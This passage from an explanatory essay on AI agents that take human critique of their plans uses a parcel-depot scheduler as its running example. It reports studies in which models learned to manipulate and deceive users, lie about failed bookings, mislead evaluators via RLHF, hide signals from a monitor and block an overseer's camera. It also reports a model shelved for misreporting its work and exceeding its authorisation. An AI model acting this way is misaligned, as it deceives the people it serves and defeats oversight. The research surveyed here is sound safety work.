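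The decoy can also mislead an agent that learns from choices. Under the logistic model, the odds of choosing F over G depend only on the values of F and G, not on the other options. If H raises F's share from 50% to 65% and G gets the rest, an agent using that model with the earlier γ of about 0.17 will conclude that F is worth about 3.6 points more to the manager than G, although she values them equally. The agent will then favour schedules like F on later evenings, even without a decoy.

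An agent can steer even perfectly rational people by leaving out good rivals to the plan it favors. If the scheduler shows A beside two schedules that deliver 700 parcels and are just as noisy, any sensible manager will pick A. An agent that chooses its menu by expected utility of selection has no reason to leave out good rivals, as long as it uses an honest estimate of what she might want. The danger arises when the agent's reward depends on which plan she picks and it uses the menu to raise that reward.

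### Rewarding an agent for approval

A designer might try to remove this conflict by rewarding the scheduler for the manager's approval instead of for parcels. The scheduler would then get the same reward whichever schedule she approved, but anything that made a schedule look good to her would increase its reward.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this incentive in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their test conversations. In each round, the model talked to simulated users who gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of what users had liked and less of what they had disliked.

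In one setting, a user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it had never tried, or talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or violence, leave out the risks of harmful actions, and agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

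Williams and colleagues trained a model in a therapy-like setting where only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give it to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no deterioration.

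Two remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. A negotiable agent could similarly persuade a person to drop an awkward critique.

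The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. In one setting, users who take harmful advice enjoy the result and then rate the assistant more highly, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how common such manipulation is in products.

Evidence from a newer model is more mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate several replies to each synthetic prompt, then selected those that a preference model scored highest. Developers use preference models in training to predict which replies people or other judges would favour. This one sometimes favoured replies that had the potential to disempower the user, even when replies without that potential were available. But it had no strong preference for them, although raw user feedback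 would have suggested one. *Who's in Charge?* warns that if preference data mainly records momentary satisfaction, training on it may not reliably protect people from losing control over the longer term.

### When a wrong answer becomes more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people as evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then trains a language model to score well on it.

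In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. These experiments used two reward models. One imitated judgements of answers and arguments for this task, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming task, the model wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

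Thirty-five people judged answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged programs, with 10 minutes for each. They earned more for correct verdicts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved the models' work more often.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
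|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The question-answering models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

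In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the code behind these results. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. During training, the language model was given such a short extract that it lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

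Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the missing-information problems but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments.

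In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended withholding the passage as realistic, because people with little time can't check long documents. They also pointed out that popular training software often shortens inputs.

The table therefore can't show what ordinary RLHF does, but the contrast is useful for negotiable agents. When the reward model had the passage, it could favour true answers, and training made the language model more accurate. A manager with three minutes to judge a timetable for 1,000 parcels is more like the reward model without the passage. If the scheduler learns from her approval, showing her the roads, travel times and changed rounds gives it a better chance of learning to make good schedules.

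### Preferences that the agent has changed

A person may also judge a plan sincerely and accurately, but by preferences that the agent gave her. Suppose a scheduler shows a new manager only fast, noisy schedules for a year. She may come to see 40 vans a night as normal and approve schedule A, even though the scheduler does not deceive her that evening. Most methods for learning from critiques assume that preferences stay fixed, so the scheduler would treat her approval as evidence of what she had always wanted.

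*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change, including in response to the agent's actions. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100.

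If the system adds up Bob's ratings at the time of each action, ten exposures are worth

$$-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$$

If the horizon is longer than two steps, the best policy by this measure is to convert the person and keep him converted, even though he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly use a similar measure.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out unconvinced by conspiracy theories, but if he already believed them, the system would keep him believing them even if he might otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. An agent that learns a person's reward once and then maximises it for years could cause it.

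A comparison of eight ways to decide which preferences should count found that each either permitted influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the agent could do nothing in many situations. The mathematics alone can't identify the right one, because the same numbers could also represent welcome influence, such as a course that a student dislikes at first and later values.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much an agent can shift a person's preferences, without deciding which preferences are right. It measures the shift by comparing the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy with those expected under a baseline policy. It caps both the shift in any one step and the total over a longer period, so an agent couldn't get around the limit with many small nudges.

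The baseline is hard to choose because any menu may shape the manager's preferences, so there is no uninfluenced version of her to compare with. The depot could use menus drawn at random from the acceptable schedules, but someone would still have to decide which schedules are acceptable. Measuring the shift is also difficult. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) provides data for one part of that problem, recording how 1,035 people's beliefs changed while they discussed everyday questions with language models, some of which had hidden incentives.

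### Approval without reading

Approval also loses its value if people give it automatically. Take the earlier plan that is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −8 otherwise. Suppose the manager reads a fraction r of such plans and judges those perfectly, but approves all the others unread. Then

$$\text{value of waiting} = 2.8 + 3.2r, \qquad \text{share of plans approved} = 1 - 0.4r$$

If the manager reads one plan in ten, waiting for her decision is worth 3.12, hardly more than the 2.8 from acting at once. She approves 96% of plans, but so would a careful manager who read everything if 96% of the plans were good, so a high approval rate isn't evidence that she reads them. The depot could check by occasionally showing her a schedule with a deliberate fault, and stopping it before dispatch if she approves it.

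User studies only partly show how often people accept what an agent proposes. The researchers who tried Cocoa in the lab left about two-thirds of the steps they completed unedited, but they may have read those steps. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had a financial incentive to be careful, yet they approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers in the question-answering comparison even before the model was trained with RLHF. Neither study measures how often people approve plans unread in their daily work.

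It may help if the agent asks less often, because a person with two important decisions to make can spend more time on each than if she had sixty. But the agent then has to judge which decisions are important, which gives it another way to avoid scrutiny.

### Searching for plans that fool the judge

An agent that searches widely for the plan its judge will rate highest can mislead even an attentive judge. Suppose the manager judges 9,999 in 10,000 possible schedules correctly but mistakes the remaining one for the best she has ever seen. If the scheduler shows her three schedules at random, the chance that she will misjudge one of them is about 0.03%. If it instead searches a million schedules for the one she would rate highest, the million will include about 100 that she would misjudge, and it will almost certainly show her one of those.

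Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues on these grounds against building agents whose aim is a high evaluation of their plans. To such an agent, a plan that the judge overrates is as good as one that is actually better, and often easier to find. By contrast, an agent that wanted quiet nights would want to correct errors in its noise map, because an inaccurate map could lead to noisy nights. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner argues that values guide an agent's search and are not its target, so an agent that can reflect on its own thinking will try to avoid plans that exploit flaws in its values. On this view, the values don't have to withstand every possible attack.

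The main reply is that nobody knows how to give an agent exactly the right values either. If a designer accidentally rewards a scheduler for low readings on noise sensors, it may come to value low readings and send vans where there are no sensors. A powerful search then does damage without deceiving any judge. Turner answers that values can be imperfect without being disastrous, just as people can love their families without a flawless definition of love. His critics agree that some imperfections are harmless, but say this is also true of a judge's mistakes if the agent can't find or exploit them.

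This leaves open which approach is easier to get right. Turner's argument applies most directly to a negotiable agent trained to win approval. A scheduler that searches for punctual schedules and then shows some to the manager doesn't select them for their ability to fool her, so her judgement remains a fairly independent check. It becomes less independent if the designer uses her verdicts as the training reward.

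An agent that offers only a few proposals can still steer the people who judge them. It may have searched through a million schedules to pick the three it shows, and its influence comes from how it picked them.

### Approving each step before its results are known

Some designs keep approval as the target but limit what an agent can gain by manipulating it. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action an overseer would rate most highly after careful thought. The overseer judges the action itself, so the agent doesn't pursue a distant outcome by whatever route works best. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it.

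MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the total expected reward, a MONA agent in state s picks the action a that maximises

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still make long-term plans, but it learns only those whose steps make sense to the overseer. It has no incentive to prepare a trick now that will pay off several steps later.

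Suppose the depot's scheduler first writes the checklist that the manager will use to judge schedules, and then draws up a schedule. The manager gives a full checklist 0.9 and a vague one 0.8. The best schedule scores 0.6 on the full checklist and 1.0 on the vague one. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with the full checklist and 1.8 with the vague one, so the scheduler learns to write the vague checklist. Under MONA, the schedule's score can't influence how the scheduler learns to write the checklist, so it learns to write the full one.

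Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar case with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version earned less reward but wrote better programs, although both versions received the same feedback on each step.

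In the loan experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. In one example, it described identical finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA version's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without nationality, and its performance didn't suffer when the researchers changed the nationality on an application.

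In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward for both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in only one box. When the overseer's foresight was made less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to perform well, but they could still do so without blocking the camera.

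The approval must be based on a prediction rather than on what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by scoring each summary according to the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. Hidden signals about nationality returned, because the model learned to write summaries that the frozen copy would respond to. The depot manager would therefore have to rate a proposal before the vans leave, because a rating based on the morning's results would reward whatever had produced them.

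MONA can't prevent tricks that work in a single step, such as telling the overseer what she wants to hear. A decoy on a menu is another example, because the scheduler benefits from it within one menu. The agent also still has an incentive to make an action seem more useful to the overseer than it is. The steps therefore have to be small enough for people to judge well.

MONA may also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that depends on human foresight would have trouble learning such a move. For that reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They intended it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

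### Giving the work to separate systems

An agent has less opportunity to steer the outcome if it doesn't control the whole exchange. Eric Drexler proposed an "open agency" that splits the work.

1. Generative models produce varied plans on request, most of which nobody uses.
2. Separate systems criticise and compare the plans, and people choose with their help.
3. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
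4. Independent monitors check the results, which guide revisions to the plan.

At the depot, one system would draft the schedules, another would look for problems such as the school, and a third would dispatch the vans. The drafting system wouldn't choose which options the manager sees or describe its own work to the manager. Drexler notes that people already use AI in roughly this way for tasks such as travel planning. The work is divided by role, so very capable models could fill any or all of the roles.

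One objection is that a written plan may not reveal why a model proposed it. A schedule that sends vans past a competitor's warehouse could be efficient or serve an unstated purpose. Drexler argues that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, but a harmful plan might be explained very well. Critics say that overseers would also need to examine the model's internal workings while it plans. They add that a designer could give a single agent a budget, a deadline and a requirement to publish its plans, so these protections don't depend on separate systems.

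Another objection is that the parts may fail together, either by coordinating or because they share the same flaws. If three critics each miss 10% of bad plans and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. If they are copies of one model, they may all miss the same 10%. The loan experiment shows that separation alone isn't enough, since the model that wrote the summaries learned to signal to a frozen copy because its training reward depended on the copy's decision. A drafting system whose reward depended on the critics' approval would have a similar incentive.

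Finally, a system can be hard for anyone to redirect even when each of its parts behaves well. Companies and governments also divide proposing, reviewing and acting among many people, and their goals can be very hard to change.

A more formal version would check plans without relying on the proposer's intentions. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher known as davidad, separates modelling the world, planning and acting. Software would verify each policy against a model that people can understand, so a hidden purpose would matter only if the model failed to capture its effects. Some of the systems would also search for outcomes that satisfy the current specification but that people would probably reject. Unlike a decoy, this search would show people the most objectionable plan while they could still change the specification. The architecture depends on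 several unproven hypotheses, including that people could understand a sufficiently accurate model of the world. davidad has since marked the draft as largely outdated and replaced by his work on the Safeguarded AI programme.

### Keeping to the approved plan

All this effort is wasted if the agent departs from the approved plan. Suppose the manager approves schedule D, which her critique helped shape. If a van falls behind at 11pm and the scheduler sends it past the school to meet its delivery times, her critique has had no effect on what happened.

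In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a language model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of problems with how it reported its work to users. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, named these problems and also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

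Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. Both articles draw on a Wall Street Journal report, and neither reports how often the model exceeded its authorisation.

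A scheduler's own account of the night is weak evidence that it followed the plan, particularly if its reward depends on the manager's satisfaction. The depot could instead compare the approved schedule with the vans' location records, stored where the scheduler can't alter them. If a van has to leave its approved route, the scheduler could hold the van and ask the manager, unless she has already allowed that kind of change.

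## When several people disagree about the plan

The depot manager approved schedule D by herself, but it also affects other people. The head of the boarding school wants quiet nights, and the drivers want to finish early. If they all send critiques, two comments may contradict each other and both be sincere. The scheduler can't treat these critiques as evidence about one person's reward, because no single reward would explain them.

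People may disagree because they want different things or because they expect different things to happen. The manager and the head might both want the pupils to sleep well but disagree about whether passing vans wake them. Differences in belief are harder to handle than differences in what people want.

### A fixed weighting for people who share beliefs

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. This is the idea behind the Pareto set of plans, with people in place of objectives. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and its members all maximise expected utility and the group prefers whatever every member prefers. For an agent with two principals who share the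 same beliefs, a policy π is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some fixed weights, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2 \mid \pi\right], \qquad w_1, w_2 \ge 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utilities. To see why, plot each policy as a point showing its expected value to each principal. Because the agent can toss a coin between policies, the points fill a shape without dents, and each point on its outer edge is the furthest out in some direction. The weights give that direction.

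Harsanyi claimed that his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Amartya Sen later criticised it as hardly relevant to social ethics. An agent's designer can use the theorem without settling that dispute, since it reduces the bargaining to a choice of weights. But it doesn't determine which weights are fair. A scheduler that gives the manager a weight of 1 and the head a weight of 0 is also Pareto-optimal.

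### A bet on a cake

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights are inadequate when the principals have different beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights and own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Neither cares whether some event X happens, but Alice gives it a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1.

An even split gives Alice and Bob half a cake each. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if X happens and to Bob if it doesn't. Alice thinks X is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 10% likely, so each expects 0.9 of a cake and prefers the bet. If the robot observes X, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. The weights are then 9 to 1, and Alice gets the cake.

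If half a cake is worth half as much as a whole one, a robot with fixed equal weights is indifferent between all divisions, so it could settle the bet correctly by luck. Critch's version rules this out by making half a cake worth 20 to each person and a whole one worth 30. X is the event that the cake looks red to the robot's sensors rather than green. The bet is worth 0.9 × 30, or 27, to each person, compared with 20 for the even split.

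A robot with fixed weights splits the cake whenever Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, whatever colour it sees. Outside that range, one person always gets everything. At either limit, the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but one person still can't expect more than 20, so no fixed weighting gives both of them 27.

The disagreement also has to be large enough. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each. The weights after the observation would be 3 to 2, and the robot would still split the cake.

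### How the weights change

Critch describes each principal's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations that may not fully reveal the state. The two outlooks share the same actions, observations and number of steps, but can differ in their probabilities and utilities. Let $h_i$ be the history at step i, made up of the observations $o_{\le i}$ and the earlier actions $a_{<i}$. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, it satisfies this condition at every step:

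$$\pi(h_i) \in \arg\max_{\alpha}\Big( w_1 P_1(o_{\le i} \mid a_{<i})\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid h_i, \alpha] + w_2 P_2(o_{\le i} \mid a_{<i})\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid h_i, \alpha] \Big)$$

Here α is a choice of probabilities for the next action, and $P_1(o_{\le i} \mid a_{<i})$ is the probability that principal 1 assigned to everything observed so far. $\mathbb{E}_1$ is an average under principal 1's beliefs, assuming that the agent follows the policy afterwards. The value of an action now depends on what the policy does later, so the formula is recursive and one solves it backwards from the last step.

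The agent judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and gives more weight to whichever principal predicted the observations better. If both principals have the same beliefs, they always assign the observations equal probability, so only Harsanyi's fixed weights remain.

The proof turns two principals into one imaginary decision problem.

1. Before the agent starts, someone tosses a coin that lands heads with probability w₁. After heads, the world works as principal 1 believes and the agent should maximise U₁. After tails, the same is true of principal 2.
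2. The expected utility of a policy in this problem is w₁ times its value to principal 1 plus w₂ times its value to principal 2, each by their own beliefs. The best policies are therefore the Pareto-optimal ones.
3. The agent can't see the coin, so it updates its belief about how the coin landed after each observation. The updated probabilities are the new weights.

Critch concedes that this result is somewhat counterintuitive, because a person who predicts well gains influence over the goal as well as the forecast. If the head teacher misjudged the traffic on the ring road, the policy would give less weight to her pupils' sleep, though they would need it just as much. But Pareto optimality requires this pattern, because for any other policy there is an alternative that both principals would have preferred at the start.

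### The frozen-lake experiment

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and ran it on a grid called FrozenLake. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move worked as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed with probability 0.2, sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

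When moves in fact always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Each success had a probability of 1 according to principal 1 and 0.8 according to principal 2, so each one multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 1.25. After eight successes, the ratio was about six times its starting value.

This rule severely penalizes overconfidence. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero at once and could never recover. If principal 1 had instead allowed a 1% chance of failure, one failure would have cut the ratio to a twentieth, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

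The experiment illustrates the theorem but is very small. A reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* also objected to the phrase "reinforcement learning", because the agent calculates its actions from models it already has rather than learning from rewards.

"Negotiable" also means something different here, because Alice and Bob do all their bargaining before the agent starts. The policy they settle on responds to observations but, unlike the depot's scheduler, takes no further critique.

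### Agreements that require somebody to be wrong

Both people want the cake bet, but they can't both be right about the colour. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that agreements based on conflicting beliefs are less compelling than ones based on different tastes. If Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, an observer has no reason to discourage them from swapping fruit. If two people bet on the price of oil because each puts the odds at two to one in their own favour, at least one of them is mistaken. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of a duel that both men want because each is at least 85% sure he will win. They call this spurious unanimity, because the men disagree about who will win and about who they want to win, and the two disagreements cancel out.

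*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* proposes counting a change as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and there is also some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. An investment in a start-up can pass even if the founder is much more optimistic than the investor, because both would still agree to it if the investor shared the founder's optimism.

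A scheduler could apply this test before offering a deal to the manager and the head, or it could average their beliefs and their utilities separately. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proves that separate averaging is equivalent to a rule that respects unanimous preferences only when they hold under beliefs that society considers reasonable. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's average probability for red is 0.5, so the robot splits the cake and each gets 20.

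*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who each hold a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. It proves that one of the stronger principles of unanimity conflicts with respecting their tastes even when they all hold the same set.

### Whether the loser keeps to the deal

Bob accepts the bet because he expects 27. Once the cake looks red, he gets nothing and would much prefer an even split. Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that the theorem could make negotiations more successful only if the principals will still uphold the contract after the agent has settled its implicit bets.

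Desai and colleagues estimated how much future reward the losing principal would expect at each moment. They simulated the rest of the journey 100 times from each position, using that principal's own beliefs. When moves always worked, principal 2 stayed optimistic until the agent turned towards goal 1, when their estimate dropped sharply. When the first move failed, principal 1 saw immediately that the agent would never reach goal 1. The researchers worry that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation, but they did not simulate anyone deciding to leave.

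A contract can also be worth reopening when circumstances reveal a better action. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that in ordinary contracts one party may then have to pay the other to accept the change, and the gain from the better action can cover the payment. If the cake is red, however, no other division is better for both Alice and Bob, so Alice has no reason to reopen the deal. Bob can only appeal to her sense of fairness or threaten to unplug the robot.

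If Bob could insist on an even split whenever he lost, Alice would do the same, and both would get 20. The gain from 20 to 27 depends on the agent refusing later critique, which a negotiable agent is meant to accept. Many people might prefer the 20. Another reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality, because people often seem to favour a fairer outcome over an efficient one that is unfair to them.

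### Combining critiques as they arrive

Critch and Russell left to future work the case where principals keep some control over a running system. A loop for several people would need to share their reasons with each other before weighing their wishes. The theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but a critique often contains a fact that the others lack. If the head reports that vans woke 30 pupils last night, the manager should revise her beliefs rather than bet against the head's. Critch suggests that a principal might give up some weight in exchange for such information.

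Some disagreement about aims will remain, so the scheduler needs a rule for handling it. Suppose the manager and the head each score three new schedules, where zero is the score for what they would get if they failed to agree.

| Schedule | Manager | Head | Sum | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night rounds | 10 | 2 | **12** | 2 | 20 |
| Evening rounds | 7 | 4 | 11 | 4 | **28** |
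| Daytime rounds | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 |

Adding the scores, as in Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, selects the night rounds. A rule that protects whoever does worst selects the daytime rounds. Multiplying the scores favours proportional gains and selects the evening rounds, which lower the manager's score by 30% but double the head's. The first two rules require the scheduler to compare one person's points with another's. Multiplying doesn't, because doubling all of one person's scores doubles every product and leaves the plans in the same order.

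No calculation can show which of these rules is right, so the people involved would have to agree on one before they saw which schedule it picked. They could also discuss the three schedules the rules pick, but if they failed to agree, they would still need a way to decide.

### Protection against exaggeration

Each of these rules gives people a reason to misreport their scores. If the scheduler adds the scores, the head can triple hers, and the daytime rounds win with 20 points. If it maximizes the lower score, the manager can halve hers to appear worse off, and the scheduler picks the evening rounds, which she prefers to the daytime ones. If it multiplies the scores, the head can score every schedule except her favourite near zero.

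People can also gain by misreporting their beliefs, although a third reviewer of the 2018 paper thought that negotiable reinforcement learning removed this problem because a principal benefits from supplying a model that predicts well. In the cake example, suppose Alice, who is 90% sure of red, claims to think both colours equally likely, and the starting weights stay equal. If the cake looks red, the weights are 5 to 1 and she gets all of it. If it looks green, they are 5 to 9, which is close enough for the robot to split it. By her real beliefs she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20, or 29, instead of 27. Bob expects only 18, less than from an even split, so he would refuse the deal if he worked this out. Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

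Using the median offers some protection against exaggeration. Suppose the manager, a driver and the head each say how many on-time parcels they would give up to keep one van away from the school at night, and answer 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.3, below the 0.375 at which schedule D overtakes A, so the vans drive past the school. If the head says 6 instead of 0.6, the average rises to 2.1 and D wins. The median is 0.2 in both cases, so her exaggeration has no effect on it.

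*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) develops this idea for agents that learn rewards from several people's preferences. Its method estimates how much each person values each feature of behaviour, with a margin of error, then takes the median for each feature. The method is only approximately proof against strategic answers, partly because of that margin of error. But in the setting studied, where the agent can optimise each feature separately, overstating a preference without reversing its direction cannot make the final policy worse.

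Exaggeration has little effect on the median because the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the head's honest answer were 6 because the vans really do wake the whole dormitory, the median would still be 0.2 and the vans would still drive past. The scheduler could use evidence that doesn't depend on what people report, such as noise readings from the dormitory, or give each person a fixed number of points to spend over a month. Anyone who called everything urgent would run out of points, although people could still spend them strategically.

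The pupils may never be asked. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to list everyone involved and the possible actions, then simulate those people negotiating for mutual benefit. The simulation can represent people who aren't present, and nobody can sway it by exaggerating because no real person takes part. But the model may be wrong about what they would accept. At the depot, it would be safer to treat the simulated agreement as one more candidate plan that the manager, the head and the pupils can critique.

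## Comparisons with reward-maximising agents

Proposing plans, waiting for a response and replanning all take time, including the time of the person who reads the plans. A negotiable agent justifies that time only if it gets better results than an agent that maximises its reward without consulting anyone. Several experiments have compared these two kinds of agent, or similar ones, but which does better depends a good deal on how the experimenters measure results.

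### What a fair comparison needs

The obvious way to compare two agents is to score both on the reward that the designer wrote. This favours the maximiser by construction. If V is the given reward and V* is the highest value that any plan can reach, then every negotiated plan p satisfies

$$V(p) \le V^{*}$$

so the negotiable agent can at best draw. At the depot, schedule D loses to schedule A by 15 parcels. A maximiser can lose on its own reward only by failing to find the best plan. This happened to Judah and colleagues' battle agent, which nearly all of the ten people who taught it could improve on.

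A fairer score uses the person's true preferences. Suppose each van passing the school at night is as bad as one late parcel. Schedule A is then worth 930 and D is worth 955, so the maximiser has a regret of 25 despite scoring highest on the given reward. The experimenter has to know the true preferences to calculate regret, which is easy with a simulated user and hard with a person. Many studies instead record whether people accept or like the result, although people also approve plans they haven't read.

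The score should also count human effort. If the manager's time is worth 5 parcels an evening, negotiation gains 20 parcels on an evening when the reward leaves out the school and loses 5 when it leaves out nothing. If the reward is faulty on a share q of evenings, the average gain is 25q − 5, which is positive only when q is above 0.2. An experiment in which every specification is faulty, like Zhang and colleagues' ReSHAPE, sets q to 1, and one with a correct reward sets it to 0, so neither can show whether negotiation helps on average. The calculation also leaves out memory, though a scheduler that keeps the school road closed needs the manager's remark only once and benefits from it every night.

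The meaning of a gain depends on the baseline. Comparing the person and agent together with the person alone shows whether the agent helps, and comparing them with the agent alone shows whether the person helps. A harder baseline is an agent that first learns a reward from the person and then acts without consulting them again. If the agent that accepts critique beats this baseline, the back-and-forth adds something beyond the information it collects. To isolate the effect of the critique, an experimenter can give the agent the same extra time to replan but no critique, in which case the scheduler in the depot example would return plan A again.

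Regret can cover the person's mistakes as well as the agent's. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues define "assistance regret" as the gap between the reward the pair received over many rounds and the reward they would have received under the best joint policies in hindsight. A joint policy assigns an action to both the person and the agent in every situation. If the person could have signalled their wishes earlier and didn't, any reward lost as a result adds to the pair's regret.

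### Choosing from a narrowed set of actions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment with real people, the wildfire study. Its system shows a person some of the available actions at each step and requires them to pick one.

The system starts from a trained agent that scores every action. It rescales the scores so that the best action has 1 and the worst has 0, then permits the set

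$$C(s) = \{a : \tilde{q}(s,a) + W \ge 1 - \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\tilde{q}(s,a)$ is the rescaled score of action a in state s, ε is the slack, and W is a small random boost that is never negative. Without the boost, if four actions score 1, 0.93, 0.6 and 0, a slack of 0.1 permits the first two. A slack of 0 permits only the agent's highest-scoring action, and a slack of 1 lets the person choose any action.

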